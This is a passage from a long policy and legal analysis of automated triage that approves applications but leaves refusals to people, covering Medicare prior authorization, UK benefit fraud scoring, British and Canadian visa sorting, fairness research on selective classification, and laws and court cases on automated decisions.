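Hospitals in Washington reported that procedures which used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight. The figures come from a survey of 16 hospitals in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report by the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes the programme. The report describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old with severe back pain, who needed an injection that Medicare had previously covered without much delay. The company refused it on 4 March and approved it on 30 March after his doctor appealed. In the meantime, he could barely leave the house and had to cancel an anniversary cruise.

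The number of refusals also understates the effect of the reviews, because some doctors stop asking for approval. A study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA* compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country over the first half of 2026. Steroid injections in the spine fell by 7% in the WISeR states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Use of the other targeted treatments fell by 22% in the WISeR states and by 4% elsewhere. Use of treatments that Medicare had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, so the reviews probably caused the drop. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that the effect faded in the second quarter, and that the researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments would have been wasteful. Requests also fell when EviCore reviewed heart scans for Vermont's Medicaid programme,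 by 38% in little more than a year. EviCore attributed this to doctors making fewer inappropriate requests, while doctors blamed the difficulty of fighting refusals.

The trial may not last. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, but the temporary spending law that kept the programme running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Reviewers who say yes

WISeR has also produced some of the best evidence that human reviewers overrule the sorting. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first, or 58%.

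The physicians approved these requests even though the company stood to earn more from refusals, so they evidently did not treat the first result as a decision. The figures cover only the first weeks in one state, and some of the 22 may have succeeded because a doctor's office sent a missing document. That would still count in the system's favour, because a person noticed that the problem was missing paperwork, not the treatment.

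DWP's staff also seem to approve many of the Universal Credit advances that the model flags. Low refusal rates at EviCore suggest that its doctors likewise approved many of the requests the algorithm sent them. If they had refused them all, sending them requests with a 90% chance of approval would have infuriated the company's clients. Former employees said that EviCore did send fewer requests for review when doctors or employers complained.

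A high approval rate for referred cases shows that reviewers don't treat every referral as a refusal, but not whether they examined the cases they refused. A physician in Texas with an 84% approval rate might have spent ten minutes on each refused request, or might have approved every file with a complete form and rejected the others at a glance.

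## Who misses the automatic approval, and what does it cost them?

Most patients whose requests went to physicians in Texas eventually got approval, but they had to wait and risk a refusal that other patients never faced. Approvals-only automation can therefore treat groups unequally if it sends some to human review more often than others, even if every reviewer is fair and no machine refuses anyone.

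### Why some people score lower

Applicants need evidence to get a high score, and some have less of it than others. A 22-year-old who has never travelled may be as likely to go home as a frequent visitor, but she has no earlier trips to show it. A freelancer with six clients may earn as much as an employee, but a rule based on having one steady employer won't count her income. Rosa has the right record, but it is under a different name. In countries where women usually change their names at marriage and men don't, a rule that depends on matching old records can disadvantage women even if it doesn't use sex as a factor.

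Small groups can also miss the automatic approval because they have too few past applicants. IRCC built Tier 1 from groups that officers had approved 99% of the time. If officers approved 49 of 50 past applicants from a small island state, the one refusal, perhaps a mistaken one, puts the whole group below the threshold, at 98%. Even 50 approvals out of 50 would be weak evidence, because if the true approval rate were 95%, officers would still approve 50 in a row about one time in 13. A cautious statistician would want about 300 approvals without a refusal before concluding that the true rate was above 99%.

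Outsiders can't tell how IRCC handles small groups, but *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that systems that decline to decide whenever their confidence is low have a disparate impact on small subgroups. Researchers can miss this effect because they usually compare only broad groups.

A score can also be right on average but wrong for one group. Suppose the software gives 1,000 people a 98% chance of being eligible, and 980 of them are. If 900 of the 1,000 belong to a large group and 880 of those are eligible, then all 100 people in the small group must be eligible. With a 99% threshold, all 100 miss the automatic approval because the software gave them the same score as the large group.

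*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in bank lending. Past discrimination may have left some borrowers with incomplete credit histories, which makes a model less certain about them. If the bank sends uncertain cases to staff, these borrowers wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. The bank can then treat two equally creditworthy people differently because it has less data on one of their groups. The paper's argument is legal and theoretical, and it does not measure how often this happens. Sargeant and colleagues also doubt that loan officers will correct the problem, citing research in which most lenders' overrides of a model were either no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged.

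### Deciding only the confident cases

Computer scientists have studied a close relative of approvals-only automation called *selective classification*, in which a model decides only the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to people. This usually makes the model's decisions more accurate on average. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed that accuracy may improve little, or even fall, for the groups on which a model works worst.

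Researchers tested models on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text, letting each model skip more and more of the cases it was least sure about. Average accuracy rose on all five. In one task, the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. When it skipped half the cases, its accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In a task that involved identifying hair colour, accuracy for the worst group fell, because the model was most often wrong about those people when it was most confident.

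The cause is often a shortcut. For example, doctors commonly treat fluid around a lung with a chest tube, so a model trained to detect the fluid in X-rays may learn to detect the tube instead. It can then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

A case's *margin* is the model's confidence, with a plus sign if the model is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. In the invented example below, each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average margin is 1 for the larger group and −0.25 for the smaller one. The model skips every case where its confidence is below 1.

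| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the model decides every case | 84% | 40% |
| Share of cases it decides when it skips uncertain ones | 52% | 33% |
| Accuracy on the cases it decides | 96% | 32% |

If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the cases, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 91%, which looks like a success. Jones and colleagues proved that as a model skips more cases, its accuracy improves for a group it gets right more than half the time and worsens for a group it gets right less than half the time. Their proof covers a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the bell curve.

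This research is more useful as a warning about visa decisions than as a measurement of them. It mainly concerns mistakes in the cases a model decides, and Jones and colleagues left to later work the question of whether it is fair for a model to skip some groups more often. Also, the only mistake that approvals-only software can make in a case it decides is a wrongful grant, which usually helps the applicant.

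Later studies suggest that the gaps are common but not inevitable. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested a model that predicted people's incomes and skipped uncertain cases. The share of high earners it wrongly classed as low earners differed by as much as 40 percentage points between white men and black women. When the model also skipped predictions that seemed likely to be unfair, the largest gap fell to 20 points, though skipping cases then improved accuracy slightly less. A ban on automatic refusals would have sent everyone wrongly classed as a low earner to an officer, so the groups would have faced unequal risks of delay instead of automatic refusal.

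*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested a model used in education that skipped about 20% of its predictions. The share was 19–22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. It was 15–18% for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder mathematics questions. An unequal referral rate can therefore have an innocent cause, and a second figure is needed to check whether it does.

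### Who the advances model stops

DWP has published two numbers for each group that its Universal Credit advances model scores for fraud risk. The first compares how often the model referred the group's requests to staff. The second compares how often staff then refused a referred request. DWP measured each against the largest group of its kind, so a ratio of 2 means twice as likely. These are the ratios for 2024–25:

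| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that staff refused a referred request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over* | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
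| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

*Only 0.1% of the requests analysed, so this result is unreliable.

Ratios don't show how many people are affected. Suppose each group makes 10,000 requests. In the comparison groups, the model refers 1% of requests to staff, who refuse 20% of those.

| Group | Referred | Refused | Approved after a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 100 | 20 | 80 |
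| Non-UK nationals | 227 | 44 | 183 |
| Aged 55–65 | 280 | 32 | 248 |
| Couples | 83 | 4 | 79 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is the hardest to defend. The model referred them far more often, although staff found less reason to refuse them. In the example, about three times as many of them wait for a check and then get their money. DWP accepted that the model was working less well than expected for some age groups, and gave this as a reason to retrain it.

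Referred claims from non-UK nationals were about as likely to be refused as those from UK nationals (the small difference could be due to chance), so the model doesn't seem to have flagged non-UK nationals on weaker evidence. DWP can reasonably care most about whether its flags are accurate, but an honest claimant cares about her chance of being stopped, and non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be checked and then paid.

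DWP treats a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. The model passes this test for couples because both of their ratios are below 1, even though staff refused their referred requests only about a quarter as often as those of single people. In the example, nearly as many couples as single claimants are checked needlessly, although staff refuse only a fifth as many couples. The test would pass any model that flagged couples slightly less often than single people, no matter how rarely those flags were right.

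The second ratio measures what officials decided, not who committed fraud, so all of this assumes that officials refuse the right people. They may find foreign documents harder to check and refuse some honest people as a result. If half of the 44 refusals of non-UK nationals were wrong and all the refusals of UK nationals were right, the model's flags would be only about half as accurate for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, but the published ratio would still be 0.97.

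Fraudsters also complicate the figures by lying about who they are. Some of the "60-year-olds" the model flagged may have been younger people using stolen details, so DWP warns that a high ratio doesn't mean a group is more likely to commit fraud. That is fair, but a real 60-year-old can still be made to wait because fraudsters have posed as people her age.

The figure of 49.24 for people aged 66 and over comes from a sample too small to rely on, because people of that age can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or when they move from tax credits. These unusual circumstances may also be why the model flags them.

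DWP could not test for most kinds of discrimination. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have answered the question about it, and too few of the claimants the model flagged had done so. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it could measure, so the figures leave out ethnicity and disability and can't show, for example, whether older women fare worse than older men. Jones and colleagues had a similar problem. They narrowed the gaps with a training method that concentrates on the group for which the model does worst, but it requires data on who belongs to which group.

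Campaigners want DWP to stop using any model whose disparities it cannot explain. DWP withholds many details, saying fraudsters could exploit them. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*, Amnesty International replied that nobody can change their race or disability to cheat the system. But a fraudster can claim a false age or nationality, so DWP has some reason to hide exactly how the model scores people, though much less reason to hide how often it flags each group.

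### Red, amber and green

Britain's Home Office had already abandoned a "streaming tool" that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality. From 2015, the tool used a series of yes-or-no questions to rate applications red, amber or green. The tool shows how sorting alone can put some nationalities at a disadvantage, even though it didn't approve applications itself.

The rating determined how much time an officer had for each application. A 2017 report by the government's immigration inspectorate, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, gives the Croydon office's daily targets for visitor visas and its results for January and February of that year.

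| Rating | Decisions expected per day | Applications | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 13,560 | 96.36% |
| Amber | 35 | 3,662 | 81.08% |
| Red | 25 | 6,421 | 48.59% |

An officer working a seven-and-a-half-hour day had 6 minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. The extra time could help an applicant whose case needed explaining. But an officer who wanted to approve a red application had to justify it to a more senior colleague, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Managers did not have to review decisions that agreed with the rating, except in general quality checks, so an officer with a target to meet had a reason to refuse red applications.

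The low approval rate for red applications doesn't prove that the rating caused refusals, because a good rating would pick out weak applications. Among settlement applications, from people who want to live in Britain, Croydon approved 72% of those rated red and 62.5% of those rated amber, so officers clearly didn't just follow the colours. Still, when inspectors questioned some of the decisions, managers appeared to defend them by pointing to the rating.

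A later inspection found much the same. EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency*, a news report from an immigration law service, quotes the inspectors' conclusion that officers did not automatically refuse red applications. The inspectors were less sure that officers assessed every green application individually, since Croydon was by then approving 99.5% of them. People with a green rating may have had close to automatic approval, even though an official signed it off.

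The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities and automatically gave a red rating to anyone who held one. A nationality could join the list if its citizens had a high number of "adverse events", such as overstaying or working illegally. Visa refusals also counted as adverse events, which could create a loop. If officers decided 1,000 red applications from one nationality and 1,000 green ones from another at Croydon's refusal rates, they would record 514 adverse events for the first and 36 for the second. At the next review, those refusals would help keep the first nationality on the list, even if its citizens obeyed the rules as often as everyone else.

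The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a campaign group for fairer technology, took the Home Office to court in 2020 over its visa algorithm. The department had told ITPro that it used the tool only to allocate applications, "not to decide them" (*Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims*). It suspended the tool that August, before a court ruled, and government lawyers wrote that this did not mean it accepted the allegations. Trendall (2020), in *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, reports that the lawyers also said it was a good time for a redesign because the pandemic had left few applications to process.

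### Sorting without nationality

The first replacement ignored nationality and used four tests, which Neal (2023) lists in *An inspection of visit visa operations*. They were whether the applicant had travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in one of a group of European countries, in the past five years; whether the trip would cost no more than 10% of her annual income; whether she or her financial sponsor had worked for the past two years; and whether the stay would be shorter than a month. Anyone who passed at least three was classed as "non-complex" and went to a junior officer, while everyone else was classed as "complex" and went to a more senior one.

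Rosa would have passed only two tests, even with her daughter as a working sponsor. Her last visit was six years ago, and three weeks abroad would probably cost more than a tenth of her small pension. Removing nationality therefore doesn't remove the disadvantage of being poor, retired or new to travel, all of which are more common in some countries than others.

The Home Office started using nationality again in October 2021. By the end of 2022 it had 41 profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that marked applications as complex, though each also used other facts about the applicant. One profile, which could apply to a large share of the visitors from one country, was based on the finding that about 6% of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. Certain kinds of refusal could still help put a nationality on the new list, so the feedback loop may have weakened but not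 disappeared.

Neal was fairly reassured about the decisions themselves. In 81 of 100 sampled cases, inspectors saw no sign that the sorting had influenced the officer. In the other 19, officers had written that they took the sorting into account, but staff said this was standard wording. However, one office was sending every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker, and inspectors could not find a clear legal basis for this. In its reply, the Home Office (2023) said it had already carried out four of the inspectorate's five recommendations, including one to stop sorting practices that broke its own policy.

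### Waiting

The clearest effect of the new sorting was on waiting times. For applications that the Home Office received on 1 November 2022, Neal gives the share that officers decided within the 15-working-day standard:

- **Non-complex:** 92%
- **Complex:** 50%
- **Moved from non-complex to complex by an officer:** 30%

In the ten equality assessments that inspectors sampled, the Home Office had predicted a "minimal" effect on its service. Inspectors rejected this, pointing out that everyone had paid the same standard fee. The sorting can't account for the whole gap, because harder cases take longer anyway. But the office was also short of senior officers, so applicants whom the tool marked as complex joined a queue with fewer people to serve it.

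If a visa takes too long, a traveller may no longer have a reason to go. To learn what applying to Canada is like, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit immigration forums in September 2025 and used software to group them by topic. They closely read the posts in the three of 42 topics that were specifically about visitor visas. They then compared those posts with IRCC's impact assessment and the National Research Council's review, and found three mismatches.

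The first concerned understanding, because IRCC's staff can inspect the model but applicants have to guess at the rules from each other's experiences. In one forum post, a traveller described a friend who needed a visa to change planes in Canada. The friend had reported C$1,500 for a stopover of about four hours, and an officer refused him for insufficient funds. Das and colleagues took their title from the traveller's question, "Is this not enough?" They point out that such forums help people with common problems more than those with unusual ones, who are also the people software is least likely to approve.

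The second mismatch was about place. The official documents describe one set of rules for everyone, while applicants asked whether their passport, the office handling their file or an existing American visa would change how long they waited. They may have been wrong about some of this, but IRCC's impact assessment contained little information about nationality that could have corrected them.

The third was about time. Applicants compared the official processing estimates with their own waits, and one reported that the estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Another wanted her parents with her when her baby was born in November, so a visa in December would have been too late. Her parents had already been refused once, and she worried that another refusal would harm their chances later.

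This evidence shows the effects delay can have, but not how common they are or how much of the delay the software causes. Only about 5% of the posts, roughly 160, fell under the visitor visa topics, and the researchers could not recover posts that users or moderators had deleted.

### Short or reversible

DWP defends these delays by saying that the median of one day is short and that a referral doesn't hold up the main Universal Credit payment. It also argues that the alternative would be to ask everyone for evidence before paying an advance. The published ratios support its case. If people aged 66 and over were 49.24 times as likely to be referred as people aged 35 to 44, the younger group's rate can't have been above about 2%, because the older group's rate would then have passed 100%. Given the published ratios, the rate for people aged 55 to 65 can't have been above about 6%, so the great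 majority of them avoided the model's check.

A one-day delay does modest harm to most people, but more to someone with no food in the house. On balance, the delay seems justified by the need to check risky requests, but DWP has not explained why people in their late fifties should face it so much more often.

IRCC defends its visitor visa system by saying that its effects are reversible. A refused applicant can apply again, so the refusal itself can be reversed, but a later approval comes too late if she has already missed a wedding or a birth. The defence is stronger in the case of a tourist who can travel in another month.

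A government should also consider the burden of waiting when it sets the approval threshold. In the earlier calculation, a review cost 20, all for the officer's work, and automatic approval made sense for anyone with more than a 92.6% chance of being eligible. If the applicant's wait adds a burden of 30, the threshold falls to 89.5%. A department that ignores this burden will set its threshold too high and make more people wait than it should.

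## Does the law require a human refusal, and can the sorting be challenged?

A department that makes people wait longer than it should is rarely breaking the law. In Canada and the UK, it would not necessarily break the law by letting software refuse them either. Laws on automated decisions take three main positions:

| What the law allows | Examples | What could happen to Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Software may grant or refuse | Canada's immigration act | Software could refuse her, unless the department chose not to let it |
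| Software may grant but not refuse | The EU's ETIAS law, US Medicaid renewals | Only an official could refuse her |
| Software may do either, but the person can ask for a human review | The UK's data protection law since the 2025 reform | Software could refuse her, and she could then ask an official to reconsider |

### Canada's promise is only a policy

Section 186.1(5) of Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001) lets the immigration minister use an automated system "to make a decision or determination". Officers may do the same with any system the minister gives them. Parliament added this power in 2015 and did not distinguish between approvals and refusals.

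Other rules mention an officer, but that probably doesn't guarantee that a human will think about the case. A lawyer could cite the regulations, under which an officer issues a work permit if an examination establishes that the applicant will leave on time. However, section 186.1(5) lets an officer use an automated system to carry out an examination.

The ban on automatic refusals comes from government statements, such as a reply to Parliament (on openparliament.ca) that only an IRCC officer can refuse an application. A future minister could drop this policy without changing the Act. The government could also make it binding quite easily, because section 186.3 allows regulations on the processes that automated systems must follow. Tao recommends going further and writing procedural protections into the Act.

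### What the federal directive adds

The Treasury Board's directive on automated decisions does restrict IRCC, though it is an instruction within government and not an Act of Parliament. It covers a lot. According to the Government of Canada's guide to its scope, it applies to systems that merely assist an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision. Departments must publish an impact assessment before they start using a system and update it when the system changes. The rating then determines which safeguards they need. These were some of the main differences between the levels in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's text as of April 2024:

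| Impact level | Expert review | May software make the final decision alone? | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Yes | No special approval |
| II | At least one expert | Yes | No special approval |
| III | At least one expert | No | The department's most senior official |
| IV | More than one expert | No | The Treasury Board |

IRCC rates its visitor visa system at level II, where the directive would let software refuse people without an officer. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, whether it is an approval or a refusal. If IRCC had rated its Ukraine scheme at level III, software could not have issued those visas without an officer. So the directive has no level at which software may approve applications but only a person may refuse them. The requirement for a human decision also has little effect while departments keep rating their own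 systems at level II or below.

### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing, by giving people the right not to be subject to them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception is the most useful for visa and benefit decisions.

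Article 22 seems to cover favorable decisions as well as unfavorable ones. The 1995 directive relaxed its rule for contracts when the person got what she asked for, but the GDPR dropped that provision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, interprets Article 22 as covering decisions to grant credit as well as to refuse it. Bygrave pointed out that an approved applicant can still lose out, though one could argue that few people need protection from an approval and that the regulation's preamble mentions only the refusal of an online credit application.

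National laws can still restrict automated approvals less than automated refusals. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers grant claims automatically. They may also refuse part of a claim automatically when they apply binding fee scales for medical treatment, but must then offer a human review. The rule is close to approvals-only automation, but it applies only to insurance contracts.

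Germany's main rule for public bodies, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, allows a fully automatic decision only if it has a basis in law and involves no discretion. Finland adopted a similar approach in 2023. Its authorities may automate a decision if the case needs no individual judgment, or if an official has already made that judgment. The person affected must normally be able to ask for a free review, unless the authority grants her request. So a computer in Finland may refuse someone who is over an age limit, but it shouldn't decide by itself whether Rosa would go home. A test based on judgment fits the case for automation better than a ban on all automatic refusals does, because some refusals are easy and some approvals are hard.

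The most important ruling on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's highest court, the CJEU, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A man who had been refused a loan because of his SCHUFA score asked the agency to explain the score and erase some of his data. SCHUFA had only produced the score, and the bank had made the decision, so it was unclear whether Article 22 applied to the agency.

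The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the passage that Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes. The court was worried about a gap in protection. The bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

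### Would SCHUFA cover visa triage?

The ruling doesn't apply in Canada, and British courts may consider it but need not follow it. It is still a useful test of the claim that sorting is only a preparatory step.

Suppose a visa office in the EU used Britain's old streaming tool and got the results that inspectors found at Croydon, where officers approved 96% of visitors rated green and refused 51% of those rated red. A court looking for an outcome that followed "in almost all cases" would find one for the green rating but not for the red. Applicants rated red would therefore have the weaker case, even though they most needed protection.

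These percentages don't show how much the officers relied on the rating. To find out, the office would have to compare what officers do when they know the rating with what they do when they don't. A real blind check would be a good defence, because an officer who knows nothing about the rating cannot rely on it.

Rosa might do better to challenge the referral itself. The software alone determined that an officer would examine her eligibility and that she would have to wait. If this had a significant effect on her, it could count as an automated decision, whatever the officer did afterwards. A one-day wait might not be significant for most people, but a wait of several weeks could be significant for Rosa if it made her miss the birth of a grandchild.

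The information gap in SCHUFA was between two organisations, but a similar gap can open within one visa department. IRCC keeps its triage rules secret even from officers, who therefore can't explain why the software didn't approve someone. An applicant could ask both the officer and the people who run the software about her referral and learn nothing from either. A government could still fairly argue that its case differs from SCHUFA because one department does both the sorting and the deciding, and so has all the information.

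The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the new wording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In February 2026 the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) gave national governments a draft to discuss. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that this draft appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. It was only a negotiating draft, and the European Parliament must also agree to any change. The outcome matters less for visas and benefits than for banks, because both versions allow automated decisions that a law authorises.

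### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved the UK away from a general prohibition on significant automated decisions. It replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The new Articles 22A to 22D allow software to make most significant decisions, including refusals. They set tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, which could matter for disability benefits.

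An organisation that makes a significant automated decision must tell the person about it and let her make representations, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. But she has these rights only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. As with the ETA, a claimant whom an official refuses may therefore have none of these rights, even though one whom software approves has all of them.

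That is reasonable if the official examined her case, because she has already had what a human review is meant to give her. If the official merely signed the refusal, it should count as an automated decision and she should get the rights. This makes the British test more useful than a simple requirement for a human signature, but the claimant still has to find out what the official did. The ICO's draft guidance would help, because it tells organisations to record how a person was involved. However, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the regulator also found many employers describing their recruitment tools as support for human decisions when people often had no meaningful part in them.

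The ICO's draft guidance in *What is ADM?* (2026) also suggests that sorting can itself be an automated decision. It gives the example of a hospital that uses software to predict patients' risk levels and sort them by urgency. The regulator classes this triage as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved, even though the patients will presumably see a doctor later.

DWP's model for Universal Credit advances also sorts people by predicted risk. DWP could argue that a median delay of one day is far less serious than a delay in an emergency department. But the draft guidance anticipates decisions that affect some people much more than others. An organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can tell who will be significantly affected. DWP would have trouble showing that it can identify the claimants whom a delay would significantly affect,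 such as those with no food in the house.

However, DWP could argue that the monthly Universal Credit calculation, even when it counts two salaries in one month, falls under the ICO's exception for software that merely applies a simple rule set by a person. The ICO's own example of an automated benefit decision involves profiling, so it doesn't settle whether the exception applies here.

Ministers can also change the test by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. A future government could use this power to require officials to read the whole file, or to declare that a much quicker check is enough.

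Much of this is very new. On 28 January 2026 the new articles were in force only so that ministers could make regulations, but by 31 March the ICO's draft guidance treated them as current law. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the code will carry more weight than ordinary guidance because courts will have to take it into account where it is relevant.

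### A refused applicant goes to court

Applicants for Canadian visas have no similar right to a fresh human decision. If IRCC refuses a visa, the applicant can ask the Federal Court for judicial review. The judge considers whether the process was fair and the decision reasonable, but doesn't reweigh the evidence or decide whether the applicant should get the visa.

The leading case on technology is the Federal Court of Canada's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, wanted a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. The officer wrote that the business plan projected first-year profits of more than $540,000 without evidence of any clients, and made no provision for a warehouse. Haghshenas argued that the decision was unfair because it relied on artificial intelligence, namely the spreadsheet tool Chinook.

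Justice Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the information, although IRCC says that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence. But he found the use of the technology irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. Whether the refusal was upheld would depend on whether it was reasonable, and he wrote that to hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance." He found the refusal reasonable.

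He also held that visa applicants are owed only a low level of procedural fairness, since they have no unqualified right to enter Canada. An officer normally doesn't have to warn them of a likely refusal or discuss the weaknesses in their applications. Haghshenas waited more than five months for his answer, but the judge held that the delay didn't entitle him to a new decision or a fairer process. In extreme cases a court can order the department to decide an application, but this is little help to someone who has already missed the event she wanted to attend.

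Later applicants have fared no better with general objections to technology. In *Luk* (2024), the court held that using algorithms or artificial intelligence to process applications is not in itself a breach of procedural fairness, Meurrens on Immigration reports. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes two further cases:

- In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), a woman argued that an officer must have left the decision to software, because the reasons for refusing her and her relatives were so similar. The court replied that they had all submitted the same supporting documents, and that different reasons would have been more worrying.
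- In *Pjetracaj* (2025), the applicant couldn't show that the officer had used Chinook at all. The court said that even if the officer had, the applicant would need "clear evidence" that this made the decision unfair or unreasonable.

Most of these cases concern Chinook, not the software that approves visitor visas. They don't settle whether an officer may count a missing approval against an applicant. But a judge who followed them would probably ask Rosa to prove that the missing approval affected her refusal.

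### Why clear evidence is hard to find

Rosa would have to show that the software had not approved her eligibility, that the officer knew this, and that it had influenced the refusal. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, calls this a "black box" problem, in which applicants must show how technology affected the decision but often can't get the information to do so.

The applicants in the Federal Court of Canada's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) made a serious attempt at a challenge. Fatemah Mehrara, also from Iran, had applied for a study permit. Her lawyer questioned the officer under oath and filed a sworn statement by Tao, an immigration lawyer and researcher, that ran to 1,105 pages with its exhibits. But at the end of each day IRCC deleted the material that Chinook had produced, so the applicants thought it pointless to ask for a court order to see it.

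Justice Battista accepted parts of Tao's evidence but found the claim that Chinook had restricted the officer's judgment "speculative". The officer's working notes had disappeared, but the judge thought they were at most marginally relevant, because a court reviews an officer's final reasons, not her passing thoughts. The file also had no risk indicator on it, and the officer testified that she didn't know what the indicators were.

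The applicants asked the court to stop presuming that officers who use Chinook have considered all the evidence. The judge refused, noting that without this presumption officers would have to discuss every document. According to *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal scholar's commentary on Administrative Law Matters, the ruling entitles people to know "not much at all" about such technology.

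However, the judge wrote that the deletions "may not reflect best practice" and that other cases might need the missing material, particularly if an officer had seen a risk indicator. In Ocran's case two years earlier, the court had left open whether IRCC should have kept the spreadsheets, according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*. Britain's draft guidance would have organisations record how a person was involved, and IRCC was destroying some of the best evidence of that.

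Even complete statistics might not let an individual applicant prove that the system harmed her. In an earlier example, officers wrongly refused 16.5% of eligible people with hard files, and 22% once they treated a referral as a warning. Of 1,000 such people, they would then refuse 220, including 165 whom they would have refused anyway. The warning causes the other 55 refusals, but nobody can tell which ones they are, so a court could be certain that the system harms people and still be unable to identify any of them. Each refused applicant can show only a one in four chance that the missing approval changed her result.

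### Why some applicants still win

Mehrara won her case anyway. She had explained that she was a chemical engineer, that the pandemic had halted her production business, and that a management degree would help her build a new one. The officer saw no "logical progression" in this and didn't explain why. The officer also thought that taking her son to Canada would weaken her ties to Iran, although her husband was staying behind. The judge found both conclusions unreasonable and set the refusal aside.

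Other applicants have won in much the same way. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, describe two cases from 2023. In *Safarian*, the court found the officer's reasons illogical. They were mostly stock phrases, though using stock phrases isn't always a mistake. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan. The judge warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application, but didn't find that Chinook had caused the error in this case.

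The court's approach helps applicants because they don't need to know anything about the software. They can compare the evidence they sent with the reasons they received. In *Mehrara*, the judge said it shouldn't be hard to show that an officer ignored important evidence, despite the presumption that officers consider everything.

But this works only if the reasons are visibly bad. Suppose Rosa had sent a copy of her old passport and proof that she had changed her name. If the officer wrote only that a widow with a small pension and a daughter abroad might not go home, she would have a good case, because he had ignored her earlier visit. If he added that her husband had been alive during that visit and that her ties to home were now weaker, she could easily lose. Yet he might have looked for a reason to refuse her only because the software hadn't approved her. As software gets better at writing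 reasons that fit the file, a well-written refusal will become weaker evidence that an officer thought about the case.

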